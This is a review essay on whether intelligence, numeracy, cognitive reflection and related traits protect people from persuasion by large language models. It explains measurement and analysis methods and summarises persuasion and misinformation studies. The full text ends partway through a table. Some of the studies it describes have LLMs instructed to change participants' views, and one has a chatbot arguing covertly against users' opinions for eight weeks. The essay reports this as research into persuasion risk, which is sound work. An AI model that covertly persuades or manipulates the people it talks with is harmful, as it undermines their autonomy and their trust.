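# Does cognitive sophistication protect people against persuasion by AI systems?

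## What cognitive sophistication and protection mean, and how they are measured

Cognitive sophistication covers the qualities that make somebody a good thinker: intelligence, skill with numbers, the habit of checking a first answer, willingness to think hard, and knowledge. Many people assume that it also makes somebody hard to manipulate. Whether they are right matters more as large language models (LLMs), the AI systems trained on text that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, become widespread, because LLMs are good at changing minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that LLMs were more persuasive than elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. If thinking ability protects people from that kind of persuasion, the danger falls mainly on those who have less of it. If it doesn't, well-educated officials are as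 exposed as anybody else, and may be slower to suspect that they are being persuaded.

Research on how people judge arguments about contested topics does not consistently support the assumption that cognitive sophistication protects them, even though people who can spot a misused percentage or a bad inference should be harder to persuade with one. Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) reviewed this research in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*. In some studies, their prior opinions swayed more sophisticated participants less, in others more, and in others sophistication made no difference.

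Some of this disagreement may come from differences in measurement. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, point out that researchers testing much the same idea have variously used numeracy, literacy, education and intelligence as measures of "cognitive ability". A person can have a lot of one of these and little of another.

### The traits and their measures

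Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, with little help from prior knowledge. Psychologists distinguish it from crystallized intelligence, which is the knowledge a person has built up. A common test of fluid intelligence is Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker sees a series of graphics that follows a logical rule and finds the piece that comes next. The short form in *Evidence-based scientific thinking and decision-making in everyday life* has nine items, and the score is the number of correct answers.

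Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, proportions and probabilities. The Berlin Numeracy Test measures this skill with problems such as how often a five-sided die would show an odd number in 50 throws. The answer is 30, because three of the five sides are odd. Researchers also measure numeracy by asking people to rate themselves. *Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors* used both the Berlin test and self-ratings, with questions such as "How good are you at working with percentages?" answered on a six-point scale. Although both measures are called numeracy, the self-ratings record people's confidence with numbers and how much they like using them, rather than their skill.

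Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check and override a tempting first answer. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, introduced a three-problem test of it. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The algebra is easy, but 10 cents feels right, so people don't work it out. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, gave 4,407 people a version in which a drill and a hammer cost $330 together and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. Only 26% gave the correct price for the hammer, $15, while 67% answered $30.

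Psychologists have argued for years over whether reflection problems measure anything beyond mathematical ability. Meyer's team included two researchers, Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel, who had argued that they don't. The team compared eight reflection problems with eight similarly difficult questions from the Graduate Record Exam, an American admissions test, which have no tempting wrong answer. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.75 (1 would be a perfect correlation). But the reflection problems better predicted who rejected paranormal claims and who solved trick questions that involve no mathematics, and were worse at predicting numeracy. The team then told participants which reflection problems they had got wrong and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight, and the revised scores were more like those of an ordinary mathematics test, as we would expect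 if part of the original difficulty was noticing the error unprompted.

However, *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities* (Otero, Salgado and Moscoso, 2022), a meta-analysis that pools many earlier studies, found that intelligence and numerical ability together account for 69% of the variation in reflection scores, and found no evidence of a separate reflection factor. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* (Sinayev and Peters, 2015) adds that people need some arithmetic even to discover that 10 cents is wrong. The results of the experiment with second chances seem hard to explain by mathematical ability alone, though Meyer and colleagues concede that their strongest claims depend heavily on a statistical correction for measurement error. When people with high reflection scores resist a persuasive message, the reason may therefore be that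 they stopped to think, that they are good with numbers, or both, and a study that used only the reflection problems cannot show which. The same limitation applies to much research on "analytic thinking", the disposition to reason deliberately instead of following intuition, because researchers usually measure it with these same problems.

Need for cognition is a preference for effortful thinking, which people report themselves by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". People who enjoy hard thinking are, on average, slightly better at it. Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*, pooled decades of studies and found that need for cognition had a correlation of 0.19 with fluid intelligence and 0.24 with crystallized intelligence. A correlation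 of 0.19 means that need for cognition and fluid intelligence share less than 4% of their variation.

Actively open-minded thinking is the willingness to consider other opinions, and evidence against one's own. It might help people resist a skilled persuader, or it might make them easier to persuade. Researchers also measure this trait mostly by questionnaire, with items such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs". In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023), who have worked on such scales for 25 years, describe a flaw in their own. Some items ask whether people should revise their "beliefs" in the light of evidence. They suspect that religious respondents take this to mean their belief in God, while secular respondents think of something easier to give up, such as a preference between two brands of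 cola. In one study, replacing "belief" with "opinion" shrank the correlation between scale scores and religious belief from −0.42 to −0.20. People who score high on these scales are also no better than others at avoiding reasoning slanted towards their own side.

So a self-report and a test with similar labels can identify different people. In another example, *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) found that reflection scores were unrelated to how diligent, perfectionist or prudent people considered themselves, although in theory those qualities are closely tied to reflection.

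Knowledge differs from the other traits because it is specific to a subject. A cardiologist may know nothing about nuclear power. Some researchers measure knowledge of the issue under discussion, and others use a general test such as the Scientific Reasoning Scale, which *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting* describes as eleven short scenarios from science, each followed by a statement to mark true or false. Education is the crudest measure. Sultan and colleagues had to group it into three levels (secondary, undergraduate and graduate) because the studies they pooled had recorded it inconsistently. *Understanding Health Risk Comprehension* reports that education is associated with both tested and self-rated numeracy. But a degree certifies years of study in some field, so a survey that records only degrees does not measure any of the other traits.

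### The standard experiment

Most experiments on AI persuasion use the same basic design, which Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants state how strongly they agree with a claim, talk with an LLM instructed to change their position, and then state their agreement again.

In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant rated a British policy stance on scales from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned people to talk either with a persuader or with an LLM about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges, and then everybody rated the stance again. The people who had the neutral chat are the control group. Without them, the experiment would be hard to interpret, because ratings vary when people answer the same question twice.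 Suppose the average rating rises from 50 to 62 among people who talked with the persuader and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The persuasive effect is then 10 points, because the rating would have risen 2 points without persuasion. Apart from chance differences, random assignment makes the two groups alike in numeracy, politics and everything else, so the conversation is the only systematic difference between them.

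Policy stances have no correct answer, so Jones and colleagues changed the plan and used 30 two-option questions that do, mostly in physics, probability and logic. Participants answered all of them and then discussed five with an LLM, which argued for the right option in some conversations and the wrong one in others. This let the researchers measure how far participants' confidence moved and whether they switched to the LLM's answer. Acting on an AI system's answer in this way is called reliance, whether or not the person says they trust the system.

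### When a trait changes the effect

A persuasive effect is an average, and the question about sophistication concerns how people vary around it. The usual tool is a regression with an interaction term:

change = *a* + *b*(treated) + *c*(trait) + *d*(treated × trait)

In this equation, "change" is how far a person moves towards the persuader's side. "Treated" is 1 for people who met the persuader and 0 for the control group. "Trait" is a score on a test, such as a numeracy test, counted in standard deviations above or below the average (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread). The equation gives *a* + *c*(trait) for somebody in the control group and *a* + *b* + (*c* + *d*)(trait) for somebody who met the persuader. Subtracting the first from the second gives *b* + *d*(trait), the persuasive effect on a person with that score.

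If *b* is 10 and *d* is −3, the persuader moves a person of average numeracy 10 points, a person one standard deviation above average 7 points, and a person one standard deviation below average 13 points. Numeracy protects people from persuasion if *d* is negative, makes no difference if *d* is zero, and makes them easier to persuade if *d* is positive. A trait that changes the size of an effect is called a moderator.

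The coefficient *c*, which is easy to mistake for protection, measures differences associated with the trait that exist whether or not people meet a persuader. If numerate people tended to favor nuclear power more, for example, an analysis of final opinions would include that difference in *c*, because it exists in the control group too. But the difference would not show who is more easily persuaded. Researchers face the same problem when they look only at people who met the persuader and correlate their trait scores with how far their opinions moved. The result is the sum of *c* and *d*, and they cannot separate the two.

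A negative *d* does not by itself show that numeracy protects people. Nobody can assign numeracy at random, so numerate participants will also differ from the others in schooling and much else, and any of these differences may explain their resistance. They may also look resistant because they tend to start closer to the persuader's side and have less room to move. A person who already rates a stance at 90, for example, can rise by 10 points at most. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results on starting opinions. They tested whether each of 14 participant characteristics, including issue knowledge, altered the LLMs' lead over human persuaders. This is different from testing whether a characteristic altered the LLMs' effect relative to a control group, because a trait could shrink the lead simply because humans are better at persuading people who have it.

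An estimate near zero is ambiguous too. Short tests are noisy, and noise in the measure of a trait generally pulls *d* towards zero. The four-item Berlin test in the COVID-19 study had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean no random error. Detecting a moderator also takes far more participants than detecting the persuasive effect, so a small study that finds no protection is often only weak evidence that there is none.

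### Hard to move and hard to fool

A bigger problem would remain even with more data. Suppose two people each hear an LLM argue for some true claims and some false ones.

| | Movement towards true claims | Movement towards false claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 12 points | 10 points | 2 points |
| Second person | 4 points | 2 points | 2 points |

The second person is harder to persuade, and in an experiment that used only false claims would look five times as well protected. But the gap between true and false claims is 2 points for both people. The second person is moved 8 points less by false claims and 8 points less by true ones, and so is no better at telling them apart. If a trait explained the difference between the two people, the regression would give an equally negative *d* for true and false claims.

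Research on misinformation distinguishes discernment from response bias. Discernment is accepting true claims more often than false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to call claims true, or to call them false, regardless of their truth. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) compute discernment as the average accuracy rating people give to true headlines minus the average they give to false ones. To measure bias, they compare how far the ratings of true headlines fall below the top of the scale with how far the ratings of false headlines sit above the bottom. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reader who rates true headlines 0.7 and false ones 0.2 has a discernment of 0.5 and errs towards scepticism, with errors of 0.3 and 0.2. A reader who rates them 0.8 and 0.3 has the same discernment but errs towards belief, with errors of 0.2 and 0.3.

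Where people answer simply "true" or "false", researchers turn to signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception. Calling a true claim true is a hit, and calling a false claim true is a false alarm. The two measures are

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The first measure, *d′* ("d-prime", no relation to the *d* of the regression), is discernment. The criterion is response bias, and a positive value means a leaning towards "false".

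Suppose a trusting reader accepts 84% of true headlines and 50% of false ones, and a wary reader accepts 50% and 16%. Both have a *d′* of 1, but the trusting reader's criterion is −0.5 and the wary reader's is +0.5. Each would be right 67% of the time on an equal mix of true and false headlines. On false headlines alone, the wary reader would be right 84% of the time and the trusting reader 50%, even though the wary reader is no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

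Sultan and colleagues built this distinction into a regression on individual answers, where the outcome is whether a person called a headline true. A trait's own coefficient measures whether people who have more of it say "true" more readily in general. The trait's interaction with the headline's actual truth measures whether they are better at telling true headlines from false ones.

Early evaluations of Bad News, an online game meant to train people against fake news, seemed to show that it worked. *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025) recounts how Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data using methods from signal detection. In all but two cases, players had become more inclined to call news false without getting better at telling true news from false. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend judging interventions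 by their effect on discernment, largely to avoid such results.

Showing that a trait protects people against AI persuasion in the fuller sense takes more than a negative *d*. An experimenter has to have the LLM argue for both true and false claims, and then find that the trait reduces movement towards the false claims more than towards the true ones. That comparison requires questions with right answers, like those of Jones and colleagues. For policy stances, a negative *d* shows only that some people were harder to persuade, and whether they were right to resist depends on how good the arguments were.

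## Understanding an argument and accepting it: why ability can work both ways

Before a message changes anybody's mind, the listener has to take it in and then agree with it. William McGuire, an American social psychologist, called these stages reception and yielding. Reception includes both attending to the message and understanding it. In the late 1960s he argued that intelligence should affect the two stages in opposite ways. Intelligent listeners are more likely to follow a complicated argument, but they are also more likely to notice its flaws. This could be one reason cognitive sophistication seems to protect people in some studies but not others.

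### Reception and yielding

McGuire's account comes down to a multiplication:

P(change) = P(reception) × P(yielding)

P(yielding) is the probability that someone who understands the message accepts it. Suppose three people hear a technical lecture in favor of devaluing the currency. The percentages below are invented.

| Ability | Understands the lecture | Accepts it, once understood | Changes opinion | Changes opinion if everybody understands |
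|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 90% | 18% | 90% |
| Middle | 60% | 60% | 36% | 60% |
| High | 90% | 20% | 18% | 20% |

The person with low ability would accept nearly anything they understood, but they understand little of the lecture. The person with high ability follows it and notices its flaws. The person in the middle understands enough to be persuaded but not enough to object, and is twice as likely as either of the others to change their mind. The kind of regression described in the previous section would miss this pattern, because a straight line fitted to 18%, 36% and 18% is flat, and researchers would report that ability made no difference.

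In the last column, a chatbot replaces the lecture. It explains devaluation in plain words, gives an example and answers questions until the listener understands. The chance of changing opinion rises from 18% to 90% for the person of low ability, but only from 18% to 20% for the person of high ability. The least able person is now the easiest to persuade. This is a prediction from McGuire's account, not an experimental finding.

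The chatbot doesn't have to explain perfectly for this to happen. Let ability, *a*, run from 0 to 1, and let the chance of accepting an argument once understood be 1 − *a*. Let the chance of understanding rise in a straight line from *r* for the least able person to 1 for the most able. Then

P(change) = [*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] × (1 − *a*)

If the least able person understands nothing (*r* = 0), the easiest person to persuade is in the middle of the ability scale, at *a* = 0.5. If *r* is 0.25, the easiest person is a third of the way up the scale. Once *r* reaches 0.5, the least able person is the easiest to persuade, even though that person fails to understand the argument half the time.

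The prediction depends on two assumptions, and both could fail. One is that the message reaches people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instructed a chatbot to argue covertly against users' views on universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. It never came up for 40% of those users in eight weeks.

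The other assumption is that able people yield less. This should hold when the argument has flaws to find. But if the lecture were sound, and all three people had a 90% chance of accepting it once they understood it, their chances of changing their minds would be 18%, 54% and 81%. The most able person would move most. This would not be a failure of protection, because people with good discernment should move towards true claims. A more worrying case is a flawed argument from a chatbot that can answer objections as fast as the listener raises them. Ability might then reduce yielding much less than it does with a lecture or a leaflet.

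### Evidence from soldiers and students

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues ran experiments for the US Army on the effects of its training and indoctrination films. The Social Science Research Council, whose committee sponsored the published reports, summarised them in 1949. The researchers measured intellectual ability by an Army classification test or by years of schooling. More able soldiers learned considerably more facts from the films, as we would expect from McGuire's account, but they changed their opinions more than other soldiers on some questions and less on others. They changed more where the film's position was already the more common view among able soldiers, which suggests that they were judging what they heard against what they already believed.

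Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield also varied the message, in an experiment reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). In April 1945 many soldiers expected Japan to surrender soon after Germany. The researchers played some platoons a 15-minute radio program arguing that the war in the Pacific would last at least two more years. Other platoons heard a 19-minute version that kept the same arguments and conclusion but added some points on the other side, such as American naval superiority. A control group heard neither. Each figure below is the percentage of men who raised their estimate of the war's length by at least half a year minus the percentage who lowered it, with the control group's difference subtracted.

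| | One-sided program | Two-sided program |
|---|---|---|
| Did not graduate from high school | 46% | 31% |
| Graduated from high school | 35% | 49% |

Schooling changed which program persuaded the men but hardly changed how persuadable they were overall. Averaged over the two programs, the figures are about 39% for the less educated men and 42% for the graduates. If the researchers had tested only the one-sided program, schooling would have looked like protection, and if they had tested only the two-sided one, it would have looked like a weakness.

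The experiment included only 625 men, and one part of the result is less certain than the table suggests. The one-sided program's advantage among less educated men came entirely from those who already expected a long war. Its net effect on them was 64%, compared with −3% for the two-sided program, meaning that slightly more of them moved away from the program's position than toward it. Among less educated men who had expected a short war, the two-sided program was slightly more effective, at 51% against 44%. Only about one man in four expected a long war beforehand, so each group can have included only about 27 less educated men who did. The gap was still too large to attribute easily to chance. Perhaps the two-sided program was where those men first heard that there was a case for a short war.

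Some of the men also showed signs of the fault-finding that McGuire associated with intelligence. Neither program mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan. Of the men who heard the two-sided program, 23% wrote that it had left this out, compared with 13% of those who heard the one-sided program, and the difference was larger among better-educated men. Listeners were more likely to look for gaps in the two-sided program because it seemed to cover everything.

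Later experiments tested whether helping people understand a message makes them easier to persuade, which is close to the prediction about chatbots. Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, describes an experiment in which listeners heard the economic case for devaluing the dollar. More than twice as many changed their minds when the speaker stated the conclusion as when they had to work it out themselves. In another experiment, stating the conclusion helped most with less intelligent listeners. But other researchers found that it improved comprehension without increasing agreement, and suspected that some earlier studies had measured only whether people understood the speaker. One proposed explanation is that stating the conclusion helps when the subject is difficult, such as currency, but adds little when the arguments are already familiar. The evidence that simpler messages make less able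 people easier to persuade is therefore suggestive but mixed.

*Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability* (Rhodes and Wood, 1992) pooled earlier research and found that, on average, less intelligent people were easier to influence than more intelligent people. In McGuire's terms, intelligence reduced yielding by more than it improved reception. We would expect this if most of the messages in these experiments were fairly easy to understand, as a chatbot's explanations usually are. This is the best older evidence that intelligence protects people. But it concerns influence of any kind, and does not show that intelligent people were better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

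### Political awareness

The political scientist John Zaller adapted McGuire's idea to public opinion in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In his receive-accept-sample model, people receive political messages, accept some of them, and answer a survey question by averaging whichever accepted ideas come to mind. Zaller replaced intelligence with political awareness, meaning how closely people follow politics and how much they know about it.

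In Zaller's model, as Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) explain in *The RAS Model*, politically aware people receive more messages and are better at recognising and rejecting those that conflict with their values. A conservative who knows little about politics may accept a liberal argument about taxes without noticing that it is one, whereas a well-informed conservative will recognise it at once. In the model, however, the same knowledge also makes aware people quicker to accept messages that fit their values, so it does not protect them against bad arguments from their own side.

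Who is easiest to persuade depends on the situation, as in the devaluation example. A summary of Zaller's book on adambrown.info describes three cases. In a presidential election, messages are intense enough to reach even the least aware people, who change their opinions most because they accept most of what they hear. In a contested congressional race, moderately aware people change their opinions most. The most aware people are the easiest to persuade when they have no partisan reason to resist or have heard few opposing arguments, as in the early stages of the Vietnam War.

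Dobrzynska and Blais tested the model on the Canadian election of 1988, which was fought over a free trade agreement with the United States, using a survey of 3,609 voters conducted over the 47 days of the campaign. As the first half of the model predicts, more aware voters were more likely to know where the parties stood on closer ties with the United States (65% of the most aware third, compared with 30% of the least aware third). But among voters who had received the parties' messages, the more aware were no more likely to form opinions in line with their values. Among those inclined to oppose the agreement, the estimated probability of supporting it fell by 0.66 over the campaign for the least aware and by 0.55 for the most aware.

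This was a single election, and the survey could not show which messages had changed which minds. Dobrzynska and Blais also object that the theory's predictions depend on how intense and how familiar the messages are, and that these terms are vague enough for a researcher to choose the description that fits the results. Zaller later wrote that his book had dealt with opinions anchored in ideology and neglected those that are not. An AI system arguing about an obscure regulation or a disputed invoice gives people few partisan cues to recognise, so political awareness may be of little use against it.

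Survey experiments remove most differences in exposure because everyone receives the message. In 20 of them, Coppock (2016) found that people moved in the direction of the information they were given, whatever their background, initial beliefs or ideology. Some groups may have moved more than others, but the finding is evidence against the idea that some groups are immune.

### Careful thinking and shortcuts

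By 1980 some psychologists thought the older theories, including McGuire's, were incomplete. Chaiken (1980) argued that people often judge a message by simple rules, such as trusting experts, instead of working through its details. A person who does this can accept a message without understanding it.

Another experiment that Schramm reprints shows how much such cues can affect well-educated people. Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students articles on topics such as whether anybody could build an atomic-powered submarine. Some students read that an article came from a source they trusted, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that the same article came from one they distrusted, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. They learned the facts about equally well from both, with average scores of 3.4 and 3.3 out of four. But they sensibly discounted the sources they distrusted, so the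 articles produced a net change of opinion in 23% of cases when the source was trusted and 7% when it was not. Four weeks later this difference had disappeared, with net changes of about 12% and 14%.

The elaboration likelihood model, by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, covers persuasion through both careful thinking and shortcuts. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message, for example by comparing it with what one knows or looking for objections. People who elaborate a lot take the "central route", and whether they change their minds depends on the quality of the arguments. Those who elaborate little take the "peripheral route" and rely more on cues such as the speaker's reputation, the length of the message or a confident tone. The route people take depends on their ability and motivation to think about the message. People high in need for cognition should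 therefore take the central route more often, as should people with a personal stake in the outcome.

According to this model, careful thinking changes what persuades people but does not make them less persuadable in general. Suppose a careful reader moves 12 points after a strong argument and 2 points after a weak one, while a distracted reader moves 7 points after either. Both readers move 7 points on average, but an experimenter who used only weak arguments would conclude that careful thinking protects people, and one who used only strong arguments would conclude that it makes them vulnerable.

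People ought to change their minds when they hear strong arguments, but "strong" has a special meaning in persuasion research. Psychologists usually test arguments on an audience and call one strong if it prompts mostly favorable thoughts. A false argument can pass that test if its evidence is invented and the audience has no way of knowing. Careful thought catches a bad inference, but a person needs knowledge of the subject or a way to check to find out that a plausible statistic is made up.

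Caring about an issue can also make people easier or harder to persuade, depending on why they care. In *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, Johnson and Eagly (1989) pooled experiments on personal involvement and found that people were easier to persuade with strong arguments when an issue affected something they wanted to achieve, but harder to persuade when it touched their enduring values.

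### Testing the theory with an LLM

If careful thought is a route to persuasion, a conversation that makes people engage with an argument might persuade them more than a text they can skim. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in two experiments on Americans. One concerned immigration and had 1,862 participants, and the other concerned teachers' political views in the classroom and had 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing position, or in a randomly chosen direction if the participant was neutral (through a programming error, all neutral participants in the immigration experiment received the liberal side). It used one of four methods:

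- a single message, the same in approach for everybody
- a single message customised to the participant's demographic details and views
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it offered no new arguments and asked questions to help participants persuade themselves

The control groups read or chatted about board games. Argyle and colleagues expected each of the four methods to be more persuasive than the one before it. Instead, the first three had similar effects, and neither customisation nor conversation clearly improved on the plain message. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on views about immigration. The methods that worked shifted opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

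These results cast doubt on the idea that a short chat persuades people by making them think harder. They are weaker evidence that conversation and customisation add nothing. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points between methods. If a plain message moves people 3 points, an advantage of 1 point would make a conversation a third more persuasive, and the experiments could easily have missed it. The exchanges also lasted a few minutes at most, and people can type six replies without thinking carefully, or think carefully about a single message. In other experiments, where conversations were longer and contained more facts, they persuaded people more than static text did.

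The experiments also did not vary the quality of the arguments. Argyle and colleagues rightly checked that the core arguments were similar across the methods, since a difference in content could otherwise have explained a difference in persuasion. But the elaboration likelihood model predicts that engagement increases the effect of strong arguments and reduces the effect of weak ones. If GPT-4's arguments were middling, or strong to some participants and weak to others, the two effects could have cancelled out.

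The results also don't settle whether able people are harder for an LLM to persuade. Earlier researchers had mostly compared people who differed in political sophistication or similar traits, whereas Argyle and colleagues changed how people encountered an argument. Their main results pool all participants, and a further analysis divides them by starting opinion, not ability. They customised messages by choosing arguments to suit a person's background and politics. The prediction drawn from McGuire is instead about an LLM adjusting its explanation until a listener who would otherwise have been lost can follow it. To test that prediction, researchers would have to measure participants' ability, vary the difficulty of the explanation, and check understanding separately from agreement.

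## Analytic thinking and the detection of false headlines and fraud

The best evidence that cognitive sophistication protects people comes from experiments in which they judge whether news headlines are true. Most of these experiments measure analytic thinking with cognitive reflection problems, and people who solve more of them are usually better at telling true headlines from false ones.

### Lack of thought or partisan bias

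Partisan bias is the obvious explanation for why people believe invented stories about politicians they dislike. Some psychologists argue that thinking makes the problem worse, because a clever partisan can find more reasons to believe a convenient story. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, not biased*, tested this against an older idea, that reasoning usually helps and that people believe false news mainly because they don't stop to think about it. People with high reflection scores should believe more of the false headlines that favor their own side if the first view is right, and fewer if the second is.

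In the first experiment, 802 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated the accuracy of 30 headlines that looked like Facebook posts. Fifteen were true and came from mainstream news outlets, and 15 were ones the fact-checking website Snopes had found to be false, such as a claim that Iceland pays immigrants $5,000 a month to marry Icelandic women. A third of the headlines favored Democrats, a third favored Republicans, and the rest were not political. Participants then solved seven reflection problems, four of which involved no numbers. The second experiment had 2,644 participants and 24 headlines, all political.

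The table shows how reflection scores correlated with accuracy ratings and with discernment, for headlines that favored the participant's own side.

| | False headlines | True headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton supporters, first experiment | −0.25 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Trump supporters, first experiment | −0.08 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Clinton supporters, second experiment | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
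| Trump supporters, second experiment | −0.14 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

None of the correlations for false headlines is positive, so there is no sign that reflective partisans reasoned their way into believing false stories that suited their politics. Across all headlines, reflection correlated with discernment at 0.27 in the first experiment and 0.22 in the second. The relationship remained when Pennycook and Rand controlled for age, gender, education and conservatism. In the first experiment it also remained when they excluded headlines that participants had already seen, so reflective people were not just remembering the news better. But even in that experiment, reflection and discernment shared only about 7% of their variation, so reflection was a weak guide to how well any one person judged headlines.

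Pennycook and Rand also found that participants were better at telling true from false among headlines that favored their own side, and took this as evidence against partisan bias. But people can be better at judging these headlines and still be biased toward believing them. Suppose somebody accepts 90% of true headlines and 30% of false ones when they favor her party, and 60% and 15% when they favor the other party. She is more discerning about headlines that favor her party, with a gap of 60 percentage points rather than 45, but she also accepts false headlines twice as often when they favor it. *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?* (2022) cites two reanalyses of the data, in which Rathje and colleagues and, separately, Gawronski argue that the original paper underestimated the influence of partisanship. Pennycook and Rand's claim that reflection helps is better supported than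 their claim that partisanship hardly matters.

Later experiments have mostly supported that half. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond "fake news"*, tested 1,973 Americans on true, false and highly partisan headlines. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* (2023), a research review, reports that their results agreed with the original ones but that Calvillo and Smelter found the opposite.

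Pennycook and Rand found that reflective people were less likely than others to believe implausible political headlines and more likely to believe plausible ones. For each of 44 headlines, they calculated the correlation between reflection and belief, separately for Clinton and Trump supporters. This measure was closely related to how plausible other people had found the headline, with a correlation of 0.80 among Clinton supporters and 0.82 among Trump supporters. Which party a headline favored made no clear difference.

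Reflective people seem to be better at checking whether a story is plausible. This works well against stories written to spread on social media, which are often absurd. It should work less well against a false claim written to sound reasonable. Reflective people might even be slightly more likely than others to believe such a claim, but this is uncertain because the experiments included few highly plausible headlines.

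Reflective people's better judgment also did not carry over to what they said they would share. In the second experiment, they were less willing to share both false and true headlines. In three of the four comparisons, reflection had almost no relationship with how well people's willingness to share distinguished true headlines from false ones.

### The evidence from 31 experiments

Sultan and colleagues pooled 256,337 individual judgments by 11,561 people from 31 American experiments. Participants correctly judged 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones, and on average did not lean towards answering "true" or "false".

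The table shows how each factor was related to discernment and to response bias, with 95% intervals in brackets. For reflection, age, education and political alignment, the estimates compare a person one standard deviation above average with a person one standard deviation below. Discernment is measured in *d′* and averaged 1.19. For response bias, positive numbers here mean a leaning towards "true".

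| | Discernment | Leaning towards "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Higher reflection score | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) | −0.19 (−0.26 to −0.12) |
| Older | 0.38 (0.29 to 0.47) | −0.19 (−0.24 to −0.14) |
| More education | 0.07 (0.00 to 0.13) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) |
| Republican, compared with Democrat | −0.42 (−0.51 to −0.32) | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.17) |
| Female, compared with male | 0.01 (−0.05 to 0.07) | −0.07 (−0.12 to −0.03) |
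| Headline favors own party | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.20) | 0.29 (0.22 to 0.37) |
| Headline seems familiar | 0.16 (−0.03 to 0.30) | 1.03 (0.67 to 1.34) |

Reflection was more strongly related to discernment than any other personal characteristic in the table. Reflective people were also more inclined to answer "false", so an experiment with only false headlines would have exaggerated their advantage.

Education made no reliable difference to discernment. More educated people were slightly more inclined to judge headlines true, which made them slightly worse at rejecting false ones. In its press release, *Educated but easily fooled?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development presented this as a challenge to the belief that educated people are less susceptible to misinformation. However, the analysis compares people with the same reflection scores. If university teaches people to check their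 first answers, that benefit would appear in the estimate for reflection, not the one for education. The result therefore shows that education adds little beyond reflection, not that it is useless. In Pennycook and Rand's experiments, education had a small positive correlation with discernment (0.13 in both) before any adjustment for reflection. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* (2020) found that education had almost no relationship with belief in misinformation in Ireland, Mexico, Spain, Britain or the United States after adjusting for other characteristics.

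Older people did better than younger people, although earlier research suggests they share more misinformation. Sultan and colleagues warn that older people who take part in online studies may be unusually skilled with computers. The advantage may also vary by country. In the COVID-19 study, older people were less susceptible in four of the countries but more susceptible in Mexico.

Democrats were more discerning than Republicans, possibly because the two groups see different news. Some research suggests that Republicans encounter more unreliable websites and that false stories more often favor conservative positions. The gap therefore doesn't show that Republicans reason less well.

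Familiarity, which only six experiments measured, had the largest effect on response bias. People were much more likely to call a headline true if they thought they had seen it before, whether or not it was true. Earlier research found this effect at all levels of cognitive ability, so reflective people may have little protection against repeated claims.

### How analytic people can be more accurate and more partisan

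Sultan and colleagues found that people with high reflection scores were more discerning but also showed stronger partisan bias. The effect of a headline's politics on response bias was 0.16 (0.09 to 0.24) larger for people with high reflection scores than for people with low scores. The next table shows how both findings can be true, using the estimates to give the chance that a typical reader calls a typical headline true. "High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below average.

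| Reflection | Own side, true | Own side, false | Other side, true | Other side, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 23% | 66% | 15% |
| Low | 73% | 39% | 64% | 33% |

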